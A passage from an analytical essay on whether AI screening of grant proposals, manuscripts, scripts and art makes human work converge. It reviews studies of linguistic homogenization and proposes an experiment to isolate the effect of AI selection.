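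The study also doesn't show that AI judges are changing science, because the reviewers were officially human. NIH has banned them from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write their reviews, as Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues note in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024). Some may have broken the ban, as some ICML reviewers broke that conference's rules, but the simplest explanation is that the proposals changed because people used AI to write them. In the Price equation, that change belongs to the second term, not to selection.

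Applicants have reasons both to use AI help and to hide it. Since July 2025, NIH has not considered an application substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's own original work. Rewording a proposal to avoid suspicion would also make it look less LLM-assisted in studies that use vocabulary to detect LLM use.

Funders may turn to AI because they have too many proposals to read. Applications to UKRI, the United Kingdom's main research funder, have risen by more than 80% in seven years, while the number of grants has halved. UKRI is opening up data on as many as 2,000 proposals to explore whether generative AI could help with peer review, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. In Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon say it is not yet possible to pinpoint how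 much AI has contributed to such increases. If AI-assisted writing is adding to the number of proposals, it could lead funders to use AI as a faster way to sort them.

### A foundation that filters proposals with AI

The "la Caixa" Foundation already uses AI to remove proposals before peer review. This seems rare. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, has five case studies of AI, and only the one on "la Caixa" is about scoring proposals before review. The others cover tasks such as matching proposals with reviewers.

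The foundation's screen combines three language models, all much smaller than ChatGPT. They were trained on the full texts of earlier proposals and the scores human reviewers gave them. If all three put a new proposal in the lowest class, two people check it, and either of them can send it on to peer review. In 2023 the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals. The checkers sent 35 of these on to peer review, and the other 63 went no further. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that the screen flagged 122 of 714 applications in 2025.

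This makes the screen a gatekeeper, even though a person confirms every removal. The screen may not change many results, because the programme funds few proposals. In 2026 it funded 32 of 800, according to the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026). None of the 35 proposals that people rescued in 2023 won a grant.

The danger is greatest for unusual work. In 2022 the foundation tested the screen in secret, while every proposal went through normal peer review. The screen would have rejected two projects that later won funding, because both human checkers agreed to discard them. The models had flagged one of these projects and passed the other, which was shown to the checkers as part of a comparison group. Both projects were very different from what usually succeeds in the programme. The foundation warns its checkers that the models may flag a proposal because it is innovative.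 The checkers worried that knowing about the flag would make them less neutral.

Two cases cannot show how often this happens, and in both, people made the mistake the foundation fears the models will make. Human reviewers were wary of unusual ideas long before AI. *Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025) argues that the present system favours senior scientists and sidelines new ideas, and that AI could weaken those scientists' hold on funding. But a model trained on human reviewers' past scores seems more likely to preserve their preferences.

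The yearly retraining could strengthen this effect. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues explain that proposals removed by the screen will become examples of weak proposals for later versions, after human experts check the data. If both checkers missed a good but unusual proposal, the models would then learn to reject others like it. No reviewer would have scored it, so nothing in the data would correct the mistake.

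The foundation has developed charts that show how each section of a proposal affects the score a model gives it, and it hopes eventually to share such explanations with applicants. This would be fairer to applicants than an unexplained rejection, but it would also show them which sections to rewrite for a higher score.

There is no published evidence yet that applicants write differently because of the screen. The foundation could check, since it has the full texts of proposals from before and after 2023. If applicants are adapting, their proposals should have become more like earlier winning proposals since then, and the shift should be larger than at similar funders without an AI screen. The comparison with other funders is needed because the spread of ChatGPT could also have caused such a shift.

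## How far do AI gatekeepers reach into fiction, music and visual art?

Publishers, like research funders, receive more work than they can read, and several companies sell AI tools to sort it. There is little sign so far that these tools decide which novels get published. The book trade calls unsolicited manuscripts the slush pile. Jane Friedman, who reports on the trade, describes its use of AI in the headline of *AI & the Slush Pile* as "Lots of Experimenting but No Implementation (Yet)".

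### Scores for manuscripts

One of these tools is Manuscript AI, made by the publishing-software company Trilogy. According to Publishers Weekly, Trilogy trained it on about 2.7 million public-domain and copyright-cleared books. Within minutes it gives a manuscript four scores:

- Sales potential, from 0 to 100, compares the content with the sales of bestsellers in the same genre over the past 20 years.
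- Predicted rating, from one to five stars, draws on published books with known Amazon and Goodreads ratings.
- Genre fit measures whether the book matches its stated genre. A romance with no love interest for the first 60% of the story would get a warning.
- Style fit compares sentences, dialogue, tone and pace with those of successful books in the genre. A thriller with long, flowery sentences would score poorly.

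An overall score out of 100 then helps editors decide what to read first. Trilogy advises them to add "a human touch" and not to rely on the scores alone. Its managing director, Alex Dare, says that an editor can read only a couple of manuscripts a day and that 94% to 97% of manuscripts are never published. Trilogy sells mainly to medium and large publishers, but Publishers Weekly names no customers.

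The Bookseller reported that two companies at the Frankfurt Book Fair, MyPoolitzer and Quantification, showed software with the same four scores. The two products may therefore share technology. If they do, publishers who bought different brands could still get much the same assessments.

Publishers use AI for other work. Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, writes that every major publisher uses it in normal business operations. Entangled Text's *Big Five publishers use AI tools quietly while fighting* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a *Wired* report, lists emails to agents, publicity copy, cover art and marketing at three of the largest. Some agents suspect that editors also write rejection letters with AI, but an editor who does so may still have read the book and made the decision herself. AI detectors are the clearest case of software that affects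 a novel's chances. An agent withdrew a romance novel in November because of suspicions that arose after a publisher ran it through a detector, as Friedman reports in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026).

There is little research on AI screening. *Potential impacts and perceptions of GenAI in trade publishing* (Kehoe, Nagle and Feller, 2026) reviews 14 papers on publishing and other creative industries, none of which focused on literary agents. It cites one of them, based partly on expert interviews in Ukraine, for the claim that publishers use AI to screen and select manuscripts, but gives no figure for how many do.

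Publishers' stated policies mostly concern what writers may submit. Duotrope's *AI Policies*, a page from a directory of publishers and agents, reports that 91.2% of listings with a known policy allowed no AI in September 2026. But 63.2% of all listings had no known policy, so only about a third of the total had an explicit ban. Duotrope refuses to list anyone who uses AI to make editorial decisions, so its figures don't measure how common that is. The rule gives small magazines and agents a reason to keep AI out of their selection, or at least not to mention it.

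### A novel without precedents

A scorer that learns from past books can reward only features that past books had. If thrillers with short chapters have sold well, it can raise a new thriller's score for its short chapters, but not for a device that no earlier thriller used, because nothing in its data connects that device with readers' reactions. The device may even lower the score by making the book less like earlier successes. A style-fit score has this effect by design, because it measures resemblance. A sales forecast could still be high for a strange book that shared whatever readers had liked in other books.

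Past sales also reflect past editors' choices. If editors wrongly rejected one kind of novel for 20 years, the scorer has no examples of its success. Comparing manuscripts only with bestsellers could also mislead, because a trait that bestsellers share, such as short chapters, may be common in books that flopped too.

Cathryn Summerhayes, an agent at Curtis Brown, told The Bookseller she suspects that the work of Rebecca Watson, an experimental novelist she represents, "probably wouldn't make sense" to a machine, though she considers it brilliant. Summerhayes had not seen the software at work, but she could be right, given its four scores. A novel without a linear plot might match no genre well and lose points for style. If the same features also reduced its forecast sales and rating, one departure from convention would lower all four scores. Dare says Trilogy's tool gives no answer for a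 genre with fewer than 10,000 books in its data. A new kind of novel would therefore get no score, or would have to compete in a genre where it doesn't belong.

Ranking by expected quality puts an unusual novel at a further disadvantage. Suppose a competent thriller has an expected score of 60, while an unusual novel has a 10% chance of deserving 95 and a 90% chance of deserving 35. The unusual novel's expected score is 41, so an editor who reads from the top of the list may never reach it. If she did, she could find out which kind of book it was, and she would lose only some time if it was bad.

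Human readers also misjudge unusual books. They get tired, follow fashion and rely on an author's reputation, and an editor with hundreds of manuscripts may never open this one. But they do not all make the same mistakes. If 20 agents each have a 10% chance of recognising the novel's quality, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 88%. If all 20 rely on one scorer with the same 10% chance, it stays at 10%. Real agents share many tastes, so their advantage is smaller. A reader can also change her idea of what a novel can do while reading one. A scorer could learn to favour the new kind of novel, but only after somebody had published several and they had sold well.

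A score does less harm if editors use it to pick manuscripts from a pile they would otherwise leave unread. Conventional novels would then gain readers, and unusual ones would be no worse off. But unusual novels lose out if the score replaces reading that someone would have done. Laetitia Rutherford, an agent at Watson Little, told The Bookseller that AI analysis would suit genre fiction better, and that she would resist using it because literary form needs subtler judgment. Genre novels may well be easier to score, but the genres also change when a writer breaks their rules successfully.

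### Film scripts and songs

Film companies have used prediction software for longer. *Forecasting Blockbusters* describes how Warner Bros. used a tool from Cinelytic to predict box-office success, though Cinelytic said it wanted to help managers, not automate their decisions.

A newer company, Quilty, sells AI reports on scripts for $49.99 each. TheWrap tested it in 2026 on the scripts of four released films. *Christy*, a boxing film that grossed $2.3 million on a budget of $15 million, got the highest score, 71. *Barbie*, which grossed $1.44 billion, got 70, the Oscar-winning script of *Sinners* got 69, and *Die Hard* got 63. The overall score also covers how easy a film would be to make, which counted against *Sinners*. But even on commercial viability, *Barbie* scored lower than *Christy*, 57 to 61.

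Four films are too few to show how accurate a tool is, and TheWrap picked *Christy* because it had flopped. A film's success also depends on its cast, director and marketing, and Quilty scored all four as 2027 or 2028 releases, which put *Die Hard* at a disadvantage. The top three scores were so close that all three scripts earned a "conditional green light". A producer who kept every script with that rating would have kept *Barbie* and *Sinners*, but the score would not have helped her tell them from a flop. The comments on *Sinners* are more worrying for unusual writers. They included the phrase "Tarantino wannabe", and TheWrap's executive editor thought the tool had wrongly labelled the script's specificity as "cringe" dialogue.

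Such scores have begun to affect which scripts get attention. Bolies (2026) reported in *AI Script-Analysis Start-Up Quilty Strikes Preferred-Look Deal With Giovanni Entertainment* that Quilty made its first deal with a production company in June 2026. Greenlight Coverage, which also sells AI script reports, publicised three of the highest-ranked scripts from Gotham Week in New York in a sponsored post, Filmmaker Magazine's *Greenlight Coverage Celebrates Gotham Week Partnership and Recognizes Top Three Projects* (2025). This is small-scale selection by AI, though the post is an advertisement and gives no information on whether the publicity helped anyone make a film.

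In Film Threat's *Can AI Help Get More Indie Films Made?* (2026), Quilty's founder Daniel Wood says the tool gives independent filmmakers analysis for less than it usually costs. This could help a writer who has no contacts in the industry. But TheWrap's *This AI Tool Promises to Analyze Film and TV Scripts* reports that the company also offers writers a way to make their scripts more marketable. A writer can buy a report, revise her script and buy another report, which is anticipatory adaptation guided by the tool's feedback. If producers use the same tool, her revisions may bring the script closer to what the tool rates highly before any producer sees it.

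Music streaming services recommend songs partly based on what people play, so listeners' reactions affect the ranking. A record label that scored unreleased songs by their resemblance to past hits would have no such reactions to learn from. It would struggle to judge an unprecedented song, just as a publisher would struggle to judge an unprecedented novel. Changes in songs are weak evidence of machine selection, since song introductions began getting shorter before streaming arrived.

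### Do LLM judges share readers' tastes?

LLM judges might give high scores to fiction that ordinary readers enjoy and experts dislike. AI gatekeepers would then push novels towards popular taste, as bestseller lists already do. If the judges gave high scores to a style that neither group enjoys, writers could converge on it anyway. To find out whether LLM judgments match those of either group, researchers would need experts, ordinary readers and LLMs to judge the same passages.

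*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) had two groups judge pairs of excerpts: 28 expert writers from graduate creative-writing programmes and 131 college-educated lay readers from the United States and the United Kingdom. Each pair had the same content, with one excerpt by a person and one by an AI, and the judges did not know which was which. They chose the better-written excerpt and the one closer to the original author's style. The experts had also written human excerpts for the study, but never judged their own. Giving the same pairs to LLM judges would show which group they agreed with.

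Research that uses LLMs to judge fiction often tests something other than gatekeeping. *LLM Review* (2026) had GPT-4o score science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including character depth and ethical themes, and averaged three scores for each story. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove any consistent preference. The list of qualities can also narrow what counts as good, because a fine story with no ethical theme would lose points.

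*SAGE* (2026) had an LLM assess literature in several rounds, with checks for bias and for sufficient evidence, and reports more than 94% agreement between ratings. Such high consistency doesn't show that the ratings measure literary quality, since a judge that always preferred the longer book would also be perfectly consistent.

For other kinds of text, researchers have compared LLMs directly with experts and lay readers. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two LLMs rated summaries that experts and paid crowd workers had also rated. The LLMs' ratings of coherence, consistency and relevance were closer to the experts' than to the crowd workers'. On consistency, Gemma 3's agreement with the experts was 0.65, while the crowd workers' was −0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

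Fluency was the exception, as both the LLMs and the crowd agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. This is the closest the study comes to showing lay readers and machines both differing from experts in the same way, but the two groups may have differed in different ways. The LLMs gave much lower fluency scores than the experts did.

LLMs can also share preferences that experts reject. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared LLM and expert judgments of literature reviews, which summarise research on a topic. Two LLM judges, from Qwen and DeepSeek, agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, even where they matched the experts poorly. The experts agreed with each other about overall usefulness 86% of the time, so subjectivity alone doesn't explain why the LLMs disagreed with them. The study suggests that the LLMs overvalued surface polish and gave too little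 weight to whether claims were supported.

LLMs' taste therefore seems to overlap only partly with popular taste. In the earlier tests, LLMs liked GPT-4's product descriptions far more than people did, but this was not true of its unlabelled versions of Queneau's exercises. None of these studies compares all three groups on novels or short stories, so they don't show whether an AI gatekeeper would favour bestsellers, prize-winners or something else.

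### What artists made with image generators

Visual art has better data on how people's work changes, but the data concern AI as a tool, not as a gatekeeper. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing platform, including about 5,800 known to have adopted image generators. They compared changes in adopters' work with changes in other artists' work over the same period. They measured how far each work was from others in what it shows (content novelty) and in its pixel-level style (visual novelty).

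| | Average work | Most novel work |
|---|---|---|
| Content novelty | Fell | Rose |
| Visual novelty | Fell | Fell |

The rise was only marginally significant. An average can fall while the maximum rises if artists make more work. For example, an artist who used to post ten pictures might now post twenty, most of them ordinary but one stranger than anything she made before. Adopters did post much more, and after six months their works received about three favourites per 100 views, up from two.

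*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025) later examined whether this extra output produced new ideas. The study represented each picture's subject as a point in space and drew the tightest boundary around all the points, like a rubber band around pins. Pictures at the corners of the boundary counted as new ideas. Artists who used AI contributed about 2.2% more of these than similar artists who did not. They did so by making more pictures, a smaller share of which had new ideas. If they had made only as many pictures as the others, they would have contributed about 2.1% fewer new ideas.

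New ideas also came from more people. Among artists who adopted AI, the top 10% made nearly 35% of the group's boundary works before image generators, but only about 23% by the end of 2023. However, the platform mainly serves hobbyists, and the measure counts a picture as new regardless of its quality.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Gordon Burtch objects that neither study separates surface form from underlying ideas, and that artists may have changed their subjects because audiences or the platform changed. The first objection seems too strong, because Zhou and Lee measured subject and visual style separately. The second is harder to dismiss, though comparing adopters with other artists accounts for changes that affected both groups equally.

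Art on a platform can also change because artists leave or post less. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators on the Japanese-style art site Pixiv who did not adopt AI posted less after a major image generator appeared. Comic artists' posting changed less, because comics need a consistent style from one picture to the next. According to *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, on two Chinese platforms, artists posted less after one launched an image generator and more after the other banned AI art. If the artists who leave have a distinctive style, a platform's art becomes more uniform even though no artist has changed their work to suit an AI gatekeeper.

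None of these studies involves an AI choosing among artworks, so they provide no evidence that AI selection has changed visual art. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* examines competitions where people make images with AI, but other users select the images by liking them and building on them. Researchers could adapt such a competition by showing some artists a ranking based on people's likes and others a ranking by an AI judge. If the two groups' images then changed in different ways, the difference would come from the judge, since both groups would have the same tools.

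## Is human writing becoming more alike, and is selection the cause?

Some kinds of writing have become more alike in style since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the evidence comes from stories, news articles, scientific papers and chat messages, which AI systems rarely screened before people read them. Several other explanations therefore fit the evidence at least as well as AI gatekeepers do.

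### Differences in complexity

The largest study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), analysed more than 880,000 texts. To look for a trend, it used 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative-writing forum, 379,583 articles from the American local-news network Patch, and 80,238 abstracts that computer scientists posted on the preprint site arXiv. The collections run from January 2018 to November 2024, except for Patch, which ends a year earlier.

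The researchers scored each text on five features:

- how likely two words picked at random from the text are to be the same
- how unpredictable its choice of words is
- how far apart grammatically linked words stand
- what share of its words are different from one another
- how many words it uses only once

For each month, they calculated how much the texts varied on each of the five features (the variance) and averaged the results. A story with 60% different words and one with 40% have a high variance, while two stories with 50% each have none, although the average is the same. The measure therefore shows whether texts are becoming equally complex, not whether they share phrases, subjects or opinions.

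After ChatGPT's release, the spread declined in all three collections. Only Patch showed a sharp immediate drop, and its continuing decline after that was barely statistically significant. The decline on Reddit was gradual. The spread among the abstracts was already shrinking before the release, and it shrank nearly three times as fast afterwards.

The researchers also tested whether the amount of AI text in earlier months helped predict the spread in later months. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories but not for Patch. This test cannot establish cause, because some third change could drive both trends. The Reddit result is also fragile, since the model uses the previous 20 months in a series of only 83.

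Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that LLMs make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. The finding about meaning comes from a separate experiment, in which Sourati and colleagues had three LLMs rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Variation in complexity fell in most cases, by 21% to 50% where the change was significant. It rose when Llama 3 was asked to correct the abstracts' grammar, though this could be chance. Of all the rewritten texts, 87% scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is identical.

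A study of one conference seems to contradict the trend. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined all 14,262 papers from the CHI conference on human–computer interaction between 1982 and 2026, and concluded that their prose had not become more alike. Papers from 2024–2026 typically ran 18.9% more words before their vocabulary became repetitive than papers from 2021–2023. Sentence lengths varied as much as before.

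But these figures describe variety within each paper, and all papers could use a richer vocabulary while still becoming more like one another. In the collections that Sourati and colleagues studied, average complexity scores also rose while the spread between texts shrank, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Kosch and colleagues tested for convergence between papers by counting the four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of 25 papers from the same year. The share of such phrases was between 0.37% and 0.41% in the decade before 2021, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. This small rise began three years before any CHI author could have used ChatGPT on a submission. It disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest, though the drop has been seen in only one year and may not last.

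Small errors can produce trends of this size. In an early version of the analysis, the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice, which the software had counted as the authors' prose in 20 of the 25 papers.

Counting words that ChatGPT favours can also mislead. At CHI, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. A researcher who tracked only "delve" would conclude that AI's influence had grown and then disappeared.

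### Wording, ideas and meaning

Computer code makes it easier to separate how people express a solution from the solution itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Gordon Burtch's study of Kaggle contest entries, measured similarity in both. It compared the literal text of the programs, and it compared their approaches using a model that represents what a program does. Burtch checked the model on test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. After ChatGPT's release, the entries became more alike in their text, but he found no significant convergence in their approach.

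The title refers to the clearest example of the convergence, the choice of a seed. Programs that use random numbers often need this starting number, and most programmers do not care what it is. Many pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among entries with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 92% by May 2026.

Variable names and the routines for loading and plotting data converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithms did not. Burtch suggests that people tell an AI tool which method they want and leave the rest to its defaults. If that is right, ideas will also converge wherever people let the tool choose them. Contests with more AI-style comments in their code did have slightly more similar approaches, which hints at this, but the association was about half as large as the one for wording. Kaggle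 also rewards methods that beat the others, which gives contestants a reason to think differently that many essay writers lack.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that AI help can change what people argue. In its experiment, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers let 55 use GPT-4o-mini as they liked and barred the other 45 from using an LLM. Heavy users, about half of those with access, were 68.9% more likely than the group without an LLM to take a neutral position. They were as satisfied with their essays as the others but found them less creative and less in their own voice. Light users' essays resembled those of the group without an LLM.

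Access to the LLM was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to rely on it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them, which would explain some of the neutral essays.

A second part of the study avoids this problem. It used 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments, and compared the students' own revisions with those of three LLMs. The students made small changes in many directions, while the LLMs made larger changes that shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had argued that the cars' perks did not outweigh their drawbacks, but Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

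Sourati and colleagues could miss such a reversal, because a score for a whole text barely changes if one clause takes the opposite position and the subject stays the same. Genre also matters, because an opinion essay depends on its claims, while a short story has no thesis to soften and an abstract reports results that its author will check. The LLMs in the essay study also received the experts' comments, some of which asked for changes to the content, so the experts wanted part of the shift in meaning.

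### Following the same authors

An average can hide people whose writing changes in opposite directions. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) compared messages that 2,100 people posted on the chat platform Discord before and after ChatGPT's release. They measured how much better Llama 3, a recent model, predicted each text than an older model they had trained only on pre-2022 text. A large gap suggests a style typical of the LLM era.

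By this measure and several others, 18% of the authors moved towards AI style, 21% moved away from it or resisted it, and 41% kept roughly the same style while writing more about AI. The rest fitted no group. Average resemblance to AI style rose 23% by mid-2023, then fell 18% from its peak. In computer science papers, it rose 15% and then fell 12%.

Doshi and Li interpret the fall as deliberate avoidance, which would fit the accounts of writers who try not to sound like AI. But they did not ask any writers about this, and their measure may respond to any new language. Llama 3 was trained on more recent text than the older model, so new slang could look like AI style. They adjusted for topic, which removes some of this problem.

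Their results are compatible with those of Sourati and colleagues, who counted texts rather than people. A new user who posts 50 AI-written stories adds 50 texts to the Reddit collection but would not appear in a study of people who were already writing before ChatGPT. People also have less reason to use an AI when chatting on Discord than when writing stories or abstracts.

### More AI text, or different human text?

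A collection of texts can become more uniform because it contains more AI text, even if no person writes differently. The growth in AI text is a large part of what has changed on the web. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) ran a detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share was more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release.

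The true share may be higher. Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from 2019 to 2026 for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They used the same detector as Pew, added a second one for English pages, and corrected for human pages wrongly flagged as AI and AI pages the detectors missed. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text by August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones. How uniform the web looks therefore depends partly on which sites a researcher samples.

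Suppose that human texts have a variance of 1 on some measure of style, and that AI texts have the same average but a variance of 0.5. If a quarter of a collection is AI text, its variance is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.875. The collection looks 12.5% less varied, even though every human author writes as before. AI text can also hide convergence among human authors. If the AI average is one human standard deviation away from the human average, the difference adds 0.19 to the collection's variance, raising it to 1.06.

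The same problem affects counts of single features. According to Constantin, Pew found that em dash use had doubled since 2023 and Oxford comma use was up 63%. If AI wrote a third of the new pages, people's own punctuation may hardly have changed.

Sourati and colleagues used a detector to estimate how much AI text each collection contained, but they calculated the spread across all the texts, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. Removing every text that a detector flags would not fully solve the problem, because detectors can miss text that a person and an AI wrote together. They may also flag texts by people who have come to write like an AI, and removing those texts would hide the change researchers want to find. It is safer to study texts written under known conditions, such as supervision.

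### What the studies can rule out

The table shows which explanations remain open for each result. "Tested" means that the researchers caused the change themselves.

| Evidence | AI help | Imitation of AI | Different authors | Selection by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, news and abstracts (Sourati and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| LLM rewriting (Sourati and colleagues) | Tested | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
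| CHI papers (Kosch and colleagues) | Possible from 2024 | Possible from 2024 | Possible | Unlikely |
| Kaggle veterans (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*) | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Discord authors (Doshi and Li) | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Unlikely |

AI help is the best-supported explanation. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared changes in published papers on language technology with the changes an LLM made when improving 3,000 human-written passages. The changes were broadly similar, including a shift to longer and more complex words. AI help is therefore enough to produce this kind of shift, but the similarity doesn't prove that it caused the whole shift. Writing would also change in this way if people imitated AI prose or wrote for a judge that liked it.

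The model by Thejaswi and colleagues has the same ambiguity. It uses a single number for an author's conformity, which can represent either her willingness to take an assistant's suggestions or pressure from institutions that reward a standard style. Either one would make authors' writing equally similar, so we cannot tell from the finished texts which was the cause.

Speech is better than writing for detecting imitation, because people can't have an AI polish their sentences mid-conversation. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common in unscripted podcasts, and that some later became rarer. In an experiment, people who had a short text conversation with a chatbot then used more of its words when they spoke, even after a distracting task. When they had to choose between words,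 they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

The experiment shows that imitation happens, but how much of it happens outside the laboratory is uncertain. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found only a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, and many of those words had been spreading before 2022. LLMs may have learned them because they were becoming fashionable. The paper notes that a firm answer would require following speakers for years and recording both the AI text they encountered and their own use of AI.

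Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study by Sourati and colleagues, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that even people who do not use LLMs "start writing more like LLMs" to sound influential. This is plausible, but his team cannot test it with their data, which do not record who used an LLM.

A change in who writes could explain part of the trend at CHI, which nearly tripled in size as writing tools arrived. New authors may write differently for reasons unrelated to AI, and Kosch and colleagues did not follow individual authors over time. They did show that the change went beyond subject matter. Words such as "of", "this" and "while", which don't indicate a paper's topic, were enough to tell papers from before and after 2024 apart, with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A comparison of papers from before and after 2014 scored only 0.58.

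Kaggle entries might have become more alike because newcomers relied on AI. To check this, Burtch repeated the analysis with only contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT, and compared each of them with their own earlier work. Their code still became more like everyone else's, but their approaches again did not. These contestants had changed how they worked, though probably by using AI tools.

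Selection by AI is a poor explanation for most of this convergence. Kaggle ranks entries by how well they predict. Reddit users post their stories without passing an AI judge, and nobody screens Discord messages for style. Some conference reviewers do use LLMs, but shared phrases at CHI began increasing too early for this to be the cause. In research funding, where proposals have become more similar to earlier winners, the judges were officially people.

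Selection by people is harder to dismiss. If editors and reviewers prefer prose that an LLM has polished, that prose will become more common in print even if the share of authors who use LLMs stays the same. The CHI collection contains only accepted papers, so it cannot show whether reviewers favoured a style or authors had already adopted it.

AI selection may have a larger effect in hiring, where screening software is common, but résumés are private and no comparable collection of them exists. The collections that researchers can study most easily come from places where AI gatekeepers matter least, which partly explains the lack of evidence for selection.

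### An experiment that could isolate selection

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether AI selection changes later human work. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning venues, such as essay prizes or small magazines, to AI or human screening and tracking what the same authors submit afterwards. Each venue would accept the same share of submissions and publish the accepted work, so that authors had the same number of examples to copy.

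All authors would have to write without AI, in a supervised room or in software that records each keystroke and blocks pasting. This would rule out AI help as an explanation. Authors would still read AI text elsewhere, but random assignment should make that exposure similar in both groups.

Expecting an AI judge can itself change how people write, so the organisers could divide the venues into four groups:

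| | Authors know who screens | Authors know only that it may be either |
|---|---|---|
| An AI screens | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| People screen | Group 3 | Group 4 |

No author has seen any results in the first round, so a difference between the submissions to groups 1 and 3 would come from authors' expectations. Groups 2 and 4 start with the same expectations, so if their submissions diverge in later rounds, the cause must be what the judges accepted and how authors responded to it. Researchers would need to keep every submission, including the rejected ones, and have both kinds of judge score them.

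Authors who lose may give up, which could also make the remaining work more alike. The organisers could reduce this by paying everyone to submit again, whether or not they won. They should also ask for a final piece that won't be judged, to see whether any change in style lasts.

Human editors have tastes too, so authors at each human-screened venue might also converge. Comparing AI-screened venues with human-screened ones would show whether an AI narrows authors' work more than people would. Comparing venues with one another would be just as important, because a shared model might make work more alike across all of them. Using several different models at some of the venues would show whether AI judges in general cause this or whether it comes from sharing one model. Researchers should measure wording, structure and ideas separately, since the Kaggle entries converged in one of these and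 not in another.

Such a trial would need many venues, because authors at the same venue see the same winners and so do not change independently. Suppose 60 venues have 50 authors each, and changes in style correlate at 0.1 among authors at the same venue. The 3,000 authors would provide only as much information as about 500 independent ones. A cheaper option is to find venues that already plan to adopt AI screening and randomise the order in which they start. Venues that start later would serve as the comparison group, but only until they start screening too.

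The trial would also need many rounds. In the earlier worked example, a gatekeeper with a weak preference, accepting 22% of work in its favoured style and 20% of other work, took ten rounds to raise that style's share from 20% to 39%. A yearly prize would take a decade to show such an effect, but a monthly contest could show it within a year.

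## What would be lost if human work converged, and are values at stake?

An experiment like this could show that AI selection makes human work more alike, but not whether that would be a loss, which depends partly on what the work is for. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2026), Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues sort tasks by how far anyone can check the answer. Two solutions to a maths problem should reach the same result, perhaps by different methods, but a reader who asks for two stories wants different plots. They studied text by LLMs, but the distinction applies to people's work too.

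What would be lost also depends on why people value variety. They have at least four reasons, and each kind of convergence threatens some of them more than others.

### Why variety matters

Variety in human work gives people alternatives to draw on when new problems arise. If scientists stopped writing about failures because AI reviewers gave such papers low scores, few people might know how to audit a system when an audit became urgent. Convergence in ideas, topics and methods reduces these alternatives, while convergence in wording has little effect on them. A method can be hard to revive once nobody practises it, even if libraries preserve the old work. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument from human fallibility in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that most of people's truths are half-truths, so differences of opinion and ways of living are good until people become much better at seeing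 all sides of a question.

Variety also helps a group that is still looking for an answer. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who learn from their own experiments and from those of colleagues whose results they hear about. Suppose the better of two treatments does badly in early trials by chance. If everyone hears these results at once, everyone may drop the treatment, and nobody will produce the evidence that could show it is better. In some settings, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, though it took longer to agree. This advantage appears mainly when the problem is hard, but the need to keep testing alternatives for a while before settling on one applies more widely.

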